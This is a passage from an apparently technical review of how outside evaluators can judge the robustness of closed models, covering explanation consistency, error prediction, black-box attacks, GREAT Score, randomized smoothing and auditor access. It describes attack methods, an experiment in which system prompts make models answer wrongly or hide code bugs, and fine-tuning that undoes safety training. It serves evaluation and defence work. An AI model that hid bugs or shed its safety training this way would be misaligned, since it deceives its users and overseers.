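Another way to check a self-explanation is to compute attributions for it. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used LIME to find which words in a multiple-choice question raised the probability of a model's answer and which raised the probability of its explanation. If the explanation relies on the same evidence as the answer, the two rankings of words should agree. The study covered over 23,000 answers, each with five explanations, from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

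The rankings agreed only weakly, with average correlations between 0.11 and 0.22. Noise in LIME probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Average agreement also differed by at most 0.011 between right and wrong answers, so it would not help predict errors. The method requires the probability of a given text, so an evaluator who receives only generated text can't use it directly.

Admoni and colleagues report that fine-tuning the models on their better-matched explanations increased the agreement, even on other kinds of questions. A developer could therefore raise the agreement score by changing how a model explains its answers, without making the answers harder to attack.

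### Predicting errors

Agreement among several explanations, or among several answers, may be a better sign of an error than the content of one explanation. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, estimate a model's confidence in a multiple-choice answer in three steps:

1. Sample several explanations for the question, usually five.
2. Ask the model how likely it is that each explanation follows logically from the question, and use this probability as the explanation's weight.
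3. Add each explanation to the question, record the probability of the answer, and take the weighted average.

Suppose three explanations have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the answer has a probability of 0.95 given the first, 0.80 given the second and 0.20 given the third. The confidence is the weighted average, (0.855 + 0.48 + 0.02)/1.6, or about 0.85. An unweighted average would be 0.65, because the implausible third explanation would count as much as the others.

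The AUC again measures success, here at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Across five datasets, the method's average AUC was 0.859 with GPT-4-turbo, compared with 0.801 for counting how often sampled answers agree. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the best version of the method scored 0.802, and counting agreement scored 0.789. In a separate comparison, the average AUC for GPT-3.5-turbo fell only from 0.811 to 0.805 without the weights.

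Sam and colleagues also used the answers to their follow-up questions to predict errors. They trained a linear classifier on questions whose correct answers they knew and applied it to new ones. The table compares its AUC with those of two methods that need no training. One measures agreement among ten sampled answers. The other, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

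| Task | Model | Follow-up questions | Agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | Llama 3 70B | 0.953 | 0.629 | 0.666 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.706 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Llama 3 70B | 0.894 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.529 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.525 |
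| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-3.5 | 0.775 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.732 | 0.501 | 0.555 |
| Code Contests (programming) | GPT-3.5 | 0.680 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.792 | 0.500 | 0.560 |

Follow-up questions work extremely well for the Llama model. For the GPT models, which are accessible only through an API, these questions do no better than the simpler methods on factual questions, but clearly better on programming. The API's missing probabilities probably aren't the main obstacle. In a test with GPT-3.5, estimating the probability of "yes" from repeated samples lowered the AUC by less than 0.02.

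Sam and colleagues treat the models' responses as inputs to a classifier and don't interpret them as explanations, because replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text also gave useful predictions, though generally worse ones. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the models understand their own mistakes.

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) supports using agreement among a model's answers to estimate its uncertainty, with tests on eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. But *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that agreement can also be high when a model repeats the same wrong answer.

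*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that explanations of wrong answers cite words that count against the true label more often than explanations of right answers do, as judged by a simple linear classifier. This pattern would appear if models just cited evidence for whatever answer they gave. Measuring it also requires the true label, and an evaluator who has the label doesn't need to predict the error.

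### Ordinary errors and attacks

Predicting a model's mistakes on ordinary questions is different from predicting which of its correct answers an attacker could change. Agreement between repeated responses to the original prompt describes only the model's behaviour before an attack. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in all 20 samples and give the same explanation each time, then comply in all 20 once an attacker adds a paragraph to the prompt.

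In an experiment with an adversary, Sam and colleagues gave GPT models system prompts with instructions to answer questions wrongly or hide bugs in code, then trained a classifier to recognise the altered models from their answers to follow-up questions. On yes-or-no questions, the classifier was 87% accurate for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. On code, it was 99% and 100% accurate. Like the detectors for adversarial images, it detects manipulation that has already happened, so its accuracy doesn't measure how easily someone could manipulate a normal model.

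To test that, researchers would have to compute the confidence score on unaltered prompts, attack the model on each prompt, and check whether the attacks succeeded more often where the score was low. Neither Becker and Soatto nor Sam and colleagues did this. Zhang and colleagues compared explanation flip rates without an attacker, so their comparison doesn't test it either.

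## Would the same queries, or more access, tell an evaluator more?

An evaluator who can make thousands of queries to compute explanations could use the same queries to attack the model instead. Black-box attacks find only some of the failures that an attacker with the weights would find, but every failure they find is confirmed. Scores based on the model's confidence need only one query per image, but they depend heavily on how the model scales its outputs. An evaluator would learn much more from gradients and training details, though few outsiders get them.

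### Attacks that need only queries

A score-based attack uses the model's probabilities or logits. Square Attack, for example, recolours a randomly placed square of the image within the permitted limit and keeps the change if it narrows the original class's lead. It repeats this until another class takes the lead or the queries run out.

A label-only attack can't measure the lead, so it often starts with an image that already has a different label, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. If the two images are 10 apart in the ℓ2 norm, ten queries that each halve the interval locate a point on the decision boundary to within 0.01. The attack then takes small sideways steps to look for a boundary point closer to the original. SignFlip, a label-only attack for ℓ∞ limits, reverses the direction of change in randomly chosen pixels.

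A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, which anyone can check with two queries, but a failed search gives no lower bound. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

Failed searches are common against strong defences. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks, mostly with an ℓ∞ cap of 4/255. Square Attack was the strongest against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but succeeded only 16.06% of the time, compared with 79.04% against an ordinary one. The table gives success rates against seven defended networks. AutoAttack combines gradient-based attacks with Square Attack.

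| Defended network | AutoAttack (%) | Square Attack (%) | SignFlip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 |

Square Attack's success rate is 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's, and SignFlip's is less than 10%. An evaluator who took a failed black-box attack as a sign of safety would badly overestimate the robustness of all seven networks.

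Square Attack still ranks the networks in the same order as AutoAttack. Even assuming that the three older networks are weaker than the four newer ones, the chance of getting this order by luck is only 1 in 144. But the newer networks' rates are so close that their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

Other black-box attacks don't always rank networks in the same order as AutoAttack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on a substitute network and tries them on the target. Among the networks Djilani and colleagues tested, a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranks second on RobustBench, yet several transfer attacks fool it more often than they fool networks ranked far lower. Most of the substitutes were ordinary networks, which probably resembled the defence's ordinary half.

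The choice of substitute matters a lot. BASES, an attack that adjusts a mix of substitutes according to the target's answers, succeeded on 1.26% of images against Swin-L with ordinary substitutes and on 12.55% with adversarially trained ones. Doubling the number of queries helped much less, raising BASES's success rate from 13.76% to 14.05% in a separate test on a defended ResNet-50.

Square Attack looks like a better use of queries than the brittle-score for ranking image classifiers. The 3 million queries behind one CIFAR brittle-score would be enough to run Square Attack on 600 images at 5,000 queries each, and so to estimate its success rate with a standard error of at most two percentage points. That rate can also be interpreted without comparing it to other models' rates. Square Attack doesn't require correct labels, which Vora and Samala wanted to avoid needing, if an attack counts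 as successful when it changes the model's answer, as it does for Djilani and colleagues.

### GREAT Score

A much cheaper alternative never alters an image at all. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, measure a classifier's confidence on pictures from a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images:

1. Choose a class y and draw a list z of Gaussian random numbers.
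2. Use the generator to turn z into a picture G(z) of that class.
3. Send the picture to the classifier once and read off a score $f_k$ between 0 and 1 for every class k.
4. Compute
$$g = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\left\{f_y(G(z)) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(G(z)),\; 0\right\}.$$
5. Average g over all the pictures.

The constant is about 1.25. If the correct class scores 0.70 and its closest rival 0.20, then g is 1.25 × 0.50, or about 0.63. For a misclassified picture, g is 0. Li and colleagues use 500 pictures, so the whole score takes 500 queries. The pictures don't need labelling, because the evaluator chose their classes.

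They claim that the average of g is a certified lower bound on the average minimal ℓ2 perturbation of the generated images. Their theorem assumes that the scores lie between 0 and 1 and that z is Gaussian. The bound is informative about real images only if the generator also imitates them well and draws the class the evaluator asked for.

The certificate can't be right in general, because the method never tests an altered picture. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, with every brightness between 0 and 1 equally likely. A classifier correctly labels pictures above 0.5 "bright" and the rest "dark", each with a probability of 1. Every picture then gets a g of 1.25, although the average distance to the decision boundary is 0.25.

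The error seems to come from how the proof uses a lemma about Gaussian averages. If we average a function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise, shifting the noise by a distance δ changes the average by at most 0.8δ. In GREAT Score the noise is z, so the lemma limits the effect of shifting z, which would generate a different picture. But the proof applies this limit to an attacker who changes the pixels of the finished picture. It also treats a limit on the average lead as a limit for every picture, although an attacker can choose a different change for each one.

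Li and colleagues found no violations in their experiments. The scores of their 17 CIFAR-10 networks range from 0.112 to 0.583, while the gradient-based CW attack needed average changes of 1.084 to 1.943. But all 17 networks are defended. In the CLEVER experiments, CW fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average change of only 0.195. The GREAT Score of such a network would exceed 0.195 if the correct class led by more than 0.16 on average, and the lead is normally much larger in an accurate classifier.

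Even without a certificate, the score could still be useful for ranking models. Its reported Spearman correlation with RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking of the 17 networks was 0.66, although recalculating it from the printed scores gives 0.62. With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. On five ImageNet networks the correlation was 0.8, and one at least that high would occur by chance one time in 15. RobustBench has no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues compared their ℓ2 score with an ℓ∞ ranking.

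Their guarantee about sampling error is also too loose to help with 500 pictures. At 95% confidence, it puts the measured average within 0.80 of the true one, while Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, puts it within 0.08.

### Calibration and output scaling

Li and colleagues raise the CIFAR-10 correlation to 0.90 by calibrating the score. They run the CW attack on the generated pictures for all 17 networks, then try 200,000 temperatures and keep the one whose scores best match the CW ranking. They do this for four ways of turning logits into scores. A sigmoid acts on each logit separately, while a softmax produces probabilities that add up to 1. The table gives the correlations with RobustBench and with AutoAttack on the generated pictures.

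| Output scores | RobustBench | AutoAttack on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, uncalibrated | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The calibrated score is no longer attack-free, because calibration runs the CW attack on every network, which requires the network's gradients. An evaluator could perhaps calibrate on public networks and use the same temperature for a closed one. Testing this would require leaving some networks out of the calibration, but Li and colleagues chose the temperature and the output scores on the same 17 networks for which they report the 0.90.

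The choice of output scores is a bigger problem for black-box use. Interfaces usually return softmax probabilities, and an evaluator can't recover the sigmoid scores from these, because adding the same number to every logit changes the sigmoid scores but not the probabilities. The evaluator can then use only the two versions that start with a softmax, and both tend to rank robust networks below fragile ones.

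The calibrated GREAT Score may also have become mostly a measure of ordinary accuracy. Nine of the 17 networks score between 1.199 and 1.216, close to the maximum of 1.253. Their average lead is therefore at least 0.95, so the temperature must have pushed most class scores close to 0 or 1. If every class score were exactly 0 or 1, GREAT Score would be 1.253 times the share of pictures the network classifies correctly.

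### An audit of face-recognition services

Li and colleagues also scored six online services that classify faces by gender. They generated 500 faces in each of four groups: old, young, with glasses and without glasses. They treated another classifier's labels as correct, so a service scored zero on any face where it disagreed with that classifier.

Baidu had the highest overall score, 1.048, and Inferdo the lowest, 0.580. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses, and Luxand's score fell from 1.010 to 0.673. Li and colleagues suggest that glasses may be a spurious cue that makes the services less robust. But the services may instead be less accurate or less confident on these faces, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

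Comparing services is even harder. The scores imply an average lead of 0.84 for Baidu and 0.46 for Inferdo, but Inferdo might just report less extreme probabilities. As in the temperature example, Inferdo could raise its score without changing its answers.

Li and colleagues checked the scores for one service, DeepFace, with Square Attack, using 100 queries per image. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The GREAT Scores were also lower for faces with glasses (0.763, against 0.969 without) and for young faces (0.774, against 0.979 for old ones). But old faces scored slightly higher than faces without glasses, even though their accuracy under attack was lower. A hundred queries is a very short attack, so the true robust accuracies could be much lower.

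### Two simple baselines

An elaborate robustness score should at least outperform simple ones. One baseline is mean confidence, the average probability of the predicted class, which takes one query per image and no labels. GREAT Score is nearly mean confidence multiplied by a constant, which doesn't change a ranking.

It's unclear whether high confidence should count for or against a model. GREAT Score treats it as a sign of robustness, but Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident. Low mean confidence might therefore separate the defended networks from the ordinary one just as well as the brittle-score does, with a thousandth of the queries. Vora and Samala don't report this comparison.

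The other baseline is accuracy under random noise. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and counts how often the answer stays correct. If the decision boundary is flat and lies an ℓ2 distance r from the image, the share of noisy copies that cross it is Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, an error rate of 1% implies a distance of 2.33 × 0.25, or about 0.58.

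Real decision boundaries aren't flat, and noisy copies can miss a narrow region of failures, just as LIME's random samples can. For a CIFAR image, a typical noisy copy with σ = 0.25 is at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from the original, while RobustBench's attacker can change the image by at most 0.5.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee from the same noisy queries by building a new classifier, which returns the label that the original model gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the most common label has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

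$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the new classifier's answer. This is the same distance as in the flat-boundary calculation, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier.

The evaluator has to estimate p from samples. If σ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives an R of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies could raise R to 0.95. If an attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.62 covers changes of only about 3/255 per value.

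The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the model behind the interface may still fail after a change much smaller than the guaranteed distance. A customer could use the smoothed version instead, but every decision would then take many queries. Networks that weren't trained on noisy images also often classify them badly, which makes the guaranteed distance small or zero.

| Method | Queries | Outputs needed | Labels needed | What the evaluator learns |
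|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-score | 1,000 per image | Probabilities or logits | No | A possible ranking of similar models |
| Score-based attack | Up to 5,000 per image in AutoAttack | Probabilities or logits | Only for robust accuracy | Certain failures and an upper bound on robust accuracy |
| Label-only attack | Often thousands per image | Labels | Only for robust accuracy | The same, but usually a looser bound |
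| GREAT Score | 1 per generated picture | Scores for every class | Yes, from the generator | A possible ranking that depends on output scaling |
| Mean confidence | 1 per image | Probabilities | No | How confident the model is |
| Accuracy under noise | 1 or more per image | Labels | Yes | How often random noise causes errors |
| Randomized smoothing | 1,000 to 100,000 per image | Labels | Only for certified accuracy | A guarantee for the smoothed classifier |

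### When attributions are no better than guessing

Some questions about a model are easy to answer with direct queries but impossible to answer from attributions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider an evaluator who uses attributions to choose between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. They prove that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks.

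The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property these two methods share. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, which is 1. One such model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising, while another's rises to 2 and is falling by the time x reaches 1. Both get the same attribution, but increasing the feature slightly from x = 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. A single query at x = 1.1 would tell them apart.

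This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP values are usually uninformative for trained networks. It also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues test only experimentally. The theorem concerns conclusions about behaviour near one input, whereas the brittle-score averages over many inputs to rank models, so the theorem doesn't rule out the brittle-score. But it is a good reason not to trust a SHAP-based warning about a single input without further tests.

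Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that querying the model repeatedly can work better than attributions once the evaluator has defined the question precisely. For example, if at least 1% of random changes of a certain size would flip an answer, 300 random queries have at least a 95% chance of finding a flip. Questions about the worst case still require an attack.

### What more access adds

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it lets the evaluator test the actual system. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. They argue that gradients make attacks more effective and efficient, and the results from *RobustBlack* support this for image classifiers. The advantage is less clear for language models, where Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box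 attacks are competitive.

Fuller access also lets an evaluator study the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a request because of its training or because a filter blocked the answer, and an outsider can't easily tell which. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can check whether its safety training survives further training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. An evaluator could also learn from documentation that the interface randomises its scores, or that the model contains a staircase like the one in the CLEVER dispute.

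Companies worry that this kind of access could leak their models, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. For an image classifier, an interface that returned gradients would be enough to run AutoAttack. Casper and colleagues also propose secure rooms at the company, which they compare to on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.

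Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can fine a provider that refuses access. The article doesn't explicitly mention weights or gradients. It also gives no rights to other evaluators, and wouldn't help someone auditing a specialised face-recognition service.

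Some AI companies have begun to offer evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this access as roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

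METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

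Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are not allowed to own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Even METR has no access to model architecture, and none of these reports mentions gradients, so it is unclear whether METR could run a gradient-based attack.

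## What would count as validating an explanation-based robustness score?

Before using an explanation-based score on a closed model, an evaluator needs evidence from open models, where they can check the score against a strong attack. Researchers keep finding statistics that correlate with robustness, but a correlation in one set of networks can disappear in another. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a nearly linear relationship between a network's robustness and its effective dimensionality, a measure of model complexity. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) describes finding a reliable metric as a challenge.

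The tests below combine advice on evaluating defences with ideas about measurement from the social sciences. No explanation-based score appears to have passed all of them.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what it claims to measure. Scoring models by file size, for example, would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't measure robustness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks, where reliability is necessary for validity but not enough.

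Formal tests of validity come from psychology, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), because psychologists wanted to measure things they couldn't verify directly, such as personality. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence, which we can apply to a robustness score:

- **Content validity:** the tests cover everything the claim covers. Tests with ℓ∞ attacks alone can't support a claim about ℓ2 attacks.
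- **Criterion validity:** the score correlates with an external standard, such as robust accuracy under AutoAttack.
- **Convergent evidence:** the score correlates with related measures, such as the minimal perturbations that a different attack finds.
- **Discriminant evidence:** the score doesn't correlate with unrelated things, such as how many decimals the interface returns.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses convergent and discriminant validity to examine 56 benchmarks, so this approach has a precedent in AI.

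Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that people who compare two measured rates are comparing the unknown quantities behind them, which makes sense only if those quantities are comparable and the measurements are valid. In their medical example, comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate can't show that the first is better, however many patients took part. Comparing one model's robust accuracy at 4/255 with another's at 8/255 would be the same mistake.

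### Fix the claim in advance

Researchers should first write down the dataset, the perturbation norm and cap, and the score's intended use. Carlini and colleagues warn that claims about defences may be impossible to refute without a threat model, and the same applies to claims about a score. If a score failed to track ℓ∞ robustness, its inventors could say afterwards that it tracks ℓ2 robustness.

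What counts as validation depends on how the score will be used. A score used for screening must separate defended models from undefended ones, while one used for ranking must order two defended models correctly. A score used as an alarm must flag updates that weaken the model and ignore harmless ones, so researchers have to test it on successive versions of the same model. A score used as a certificate needs a proof that no input change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. A correlation is not enough, because a single counterexample refutes the certificate.

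How well a score predicts robustness also depends on which quantity it is meant to predict. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared 17 measures with the robust generalization gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. In regressions on the more robust networks, the norm of the input gradient helped explain 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% of the variation in robust accuracy on test images.

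Researchers should also fix the explainer's settings: the output type, the class to explain, the segmentation, the replacement colour, the kernel width and the number of samples. Trying five segmentations, four kernel widths and two output types, for example, produces 40 versions of a score. If all 40 were useless and independent of each other, there would be a 28% chance that at least one ranked five models in the correct order. Real versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above the 1 in 120 for a single version.

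### Choose the reference models

The reference measurement has to come from a strong attack with full access to the model, because a weaker attack can make a fragile model look robust. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a defence called Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73% under SPSA, a black-box attack, but only 39% under AutoAttack. Of the 11 published defences compared, it ranks first under PGD and ties for second-to-last under AutoAttack. A score that correctly rated it as fragile would look wrong if researchers used PGD as the reference.

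Strong attacks take a lot of compute. Kim and colleagues used ten-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken at least a year on six graphics cards. They ran both attacks on 30 RobustBench networks, and the two sets of gaps were almost proportional except for two networks. One was the Ding network, which is also among the six CIFAR-10 networks that Vora and Samala scored. A reasonable compromise would be to run PGD on every network, and AutoAttack on a random sample and on any network that shows signs of gradient masking.

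The reference set also needs robust and fragile networks that look alike in other ways. Three networks in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* have almost the same accuracy on unaltered images:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGSM examples, with masked gradients | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with a weak gradient penalty | 77.5 | 4.0 |
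| CURE (trained to have low curvature) | 77.5 | 33.5 |

A score that only reflects ordinary accuracy can't tell these three apart. Researchers can also match them on confidence by setting each network's temperature so that all three have the same mean confidence. They would also need to repeat the attacks on more images. The accuracies in the preprint are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that they were measured on only about 200 images.

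Variety also guards against Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole collection reverses within each group. Suppose three small networks have brittle-scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 and robust accuracies of 40%, 44% and 48%. Three large ones have scores of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44 and robust accuracies of 56%, 60% and 64%. Among networks of the same size, those with higher scores are more robust, so an evaluator who chose the lower-scoring of two would be wrong every time, even though the correlation of −0.76 across all six suggests that low scores indicate robustness.

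Kim and colleagues report correlations within groups of networks as well as overall. They use Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The τ between the norm of the input gradient and robust accuracy on test images was −0.17 across all the networks. It averaged 0.04 within groups of networks whose adversarial training used the same number of attack steps.

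This counts against the idea behind the brittle-score, which uses LIME weights as a substitute for the gradient. But Kim and colleagues computed gradients on training images, where an overfitted network can have extremely small gradients. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, the undefended ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs had a gradient norm of 0.0001 on training images and 0.2544 on test images. Gradients on unseen images might therefore predict robustness better.

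Finally, researchers should hold out some training methods while developing the score and use them only for the final test. An earlier study that compared only networks from standard adversarial training found that boundary thickness, a measure related to the margin, tracked the robust generalization gap. When Kim and colleagues added two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, the overall τ was −0.02, although the measure still worked well within standard adversarial training. Splitting networks at random wouldn't have revealed this, because every method would have appeared on both sides of the split. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* likewise recommends evaluating measures using distributional robustness, which emphasises the settings where a measure does worst.

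### Negative controls and deliberate attempts to fool the score

In a negative control, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the result and check that the result stays the same. In a positive control, they use a case where they already know the answer.

| Control | Expected result | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Divide a network's logits by 0.5, 2 and 10 | The score stays the same | The score measures confidence |
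| Round probabilities to two decimals | The score stays within its error bar | The score needs more precision than the interface offers |
| Submit the same network under two names | The scores differ only by chance | The error bars are too small |
| Shuffle robust accuracies among the networks and repeat the analysis, including any tuning | The correlation is near zero on average | The tuning creates a correlation |
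| Score linear classifiers with known minimal perturbations | The score ranks them correctly | The score fails even in the simplest case |

Rescaling is the most important of these controls, since an undefended network could otherwise score as robust. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measures how much a network's loss under attack changes when its weights change. Its measures are designed to be unaffected by rescaling, so that networks trained with different methods can be compared fairly.

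Fixed controls catch only the problems that someone thought of. Carlini and colleagues therefore want the inventors of a defence to try as hard as possible to break it with attacks adapted to it, and want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For a robustness score, the adversary is a model's owner who wants a good result. Researchers could train an undefended network to lower its brittle-score while keeping its answers the same. If they succeed, the score may still help a developer who wants to find weaknesses, but it's no basis for judging a company that benefits from a good score.

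### Measure the noise

One source of error is LIME's random sampling, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, list among the known weaknesses of attribution methods. The choice of images is another. Researchers can separate the two by explaining each image several times with new random seeds. If they score models A and B on the same n images with R seeds per image, the standard error of the difference in scores is

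$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(s_{\text{images}}^2 + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{R}\right)}.$$

Here $s_{\text{images}}$ is the standard deviation across images of the true difference between the models, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds of each model's score for a single image.

Suppose $s_{\text{images}}$ is 0.02 and the other two are 0.01. With 3,000 images and one seed, the standard error is 0.00045. The brittle-scores of the Engstrom and Rebuffi networks differ by 0.0006, which would be only 1.3 standard errors. Using ten seeds lowers the standard error to 0.00037. Using one seed and ten times as many images takes the same number of queries and lowers it to 0.00014. In this example, a few seeds are enough to estimate LIME's noise, and further queries are better used on new images.

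Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval without this formula. Researchers draw 3,000 images at random with replacement from the original 3,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the difference between the two models' scores on this draw, then repeat the process 10,000 times. The range covering the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Researchers must score both models on the same draw each time, because some images may raise every model's score.

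Neither method removes the upward bias from averaging absolute values. Researchers can detect it by explaining the same images with four times as many LIME samples, which should roughly halve the noise. If the score drops noticeably, noise made up a good part of it. They could also run LIME twice and multiply each weight by its counterpart from the other run. If the two runs' errors are independent and average zero, these products average to the square of the true weight, whereas squaring the weights from a single run would add the variance of the noise.

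Noise also weakens correlations. If 20% of the variation in scores between models is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.80. A low correlation may therefore mean that the researchers used too few images, which they can check only if they have measured the noise.

### How many models does a test need?

Suppose researchers will accept a score for ranking only if its correlation with robust accuracy is clearly above 0.7, and they expect it to be 0.9. (For the brittle-score, they would first reverse the sign.) Fisher's transformation,

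$$z(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

turns a correlation r into a quantity whose standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ with n models. It turns 0.9 into 1.472 and 0.7 into 0.867. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, these two values must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors apart. This gives

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{1.472 - 0.867}\right)^2 \approx 24.4,$$

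so the test needs 25 models. A rank correlation needs slightly more, between 26 and 31 depending on the approximation. Telling 0.8 from 0.7 takes about 150.

An observed correlation of 0.9 among five models has a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. With 25 models, the interval is from 0.78 to 0.96. Vora and Samala scored at most six networks per dataset, so even their perfect ordering is consistent with a much weaker relationship.

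The calculation assumes that the models are independent. Networks from one research group often share code, data and architecture, so 25 networks from five groups provide less evidence than 25 from separate groups. If the claim is that the score can rank defended models, all 25 should be defended, because a few undefended networks at the far end of the scale could produce a high correlation even if the score were useless for ranking the rest.

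### Does the score add anything?

A score can correlate strongly with robustness and still be unnecessary. Researchers should compare it with mean confidence, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under random noise. Partial correlation measures how much of a relationship remains once we account for a baseline. For a score s, robust accuracy a and a baseline b, it is

$$r_{sa\cdot b} = \frac{r_{sa} - r_{sb}\,r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sb}^2)(1-r_{ab}^2)}}.$$

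Suppose a score correlates at 0.80 with robust accuracy. If mean confidence correlates at 0.90 with robust accuracy and at 0.85 with the score, the score's partial correlation with robust accuracy, controlling for confidence, is only 0.15, so confidence accounts for almost all of the score's apparent success. If those two correlations are 0.60 and 0.50 instead, the partial correlation is 0.72, and the score adds a lot beyond confidence.

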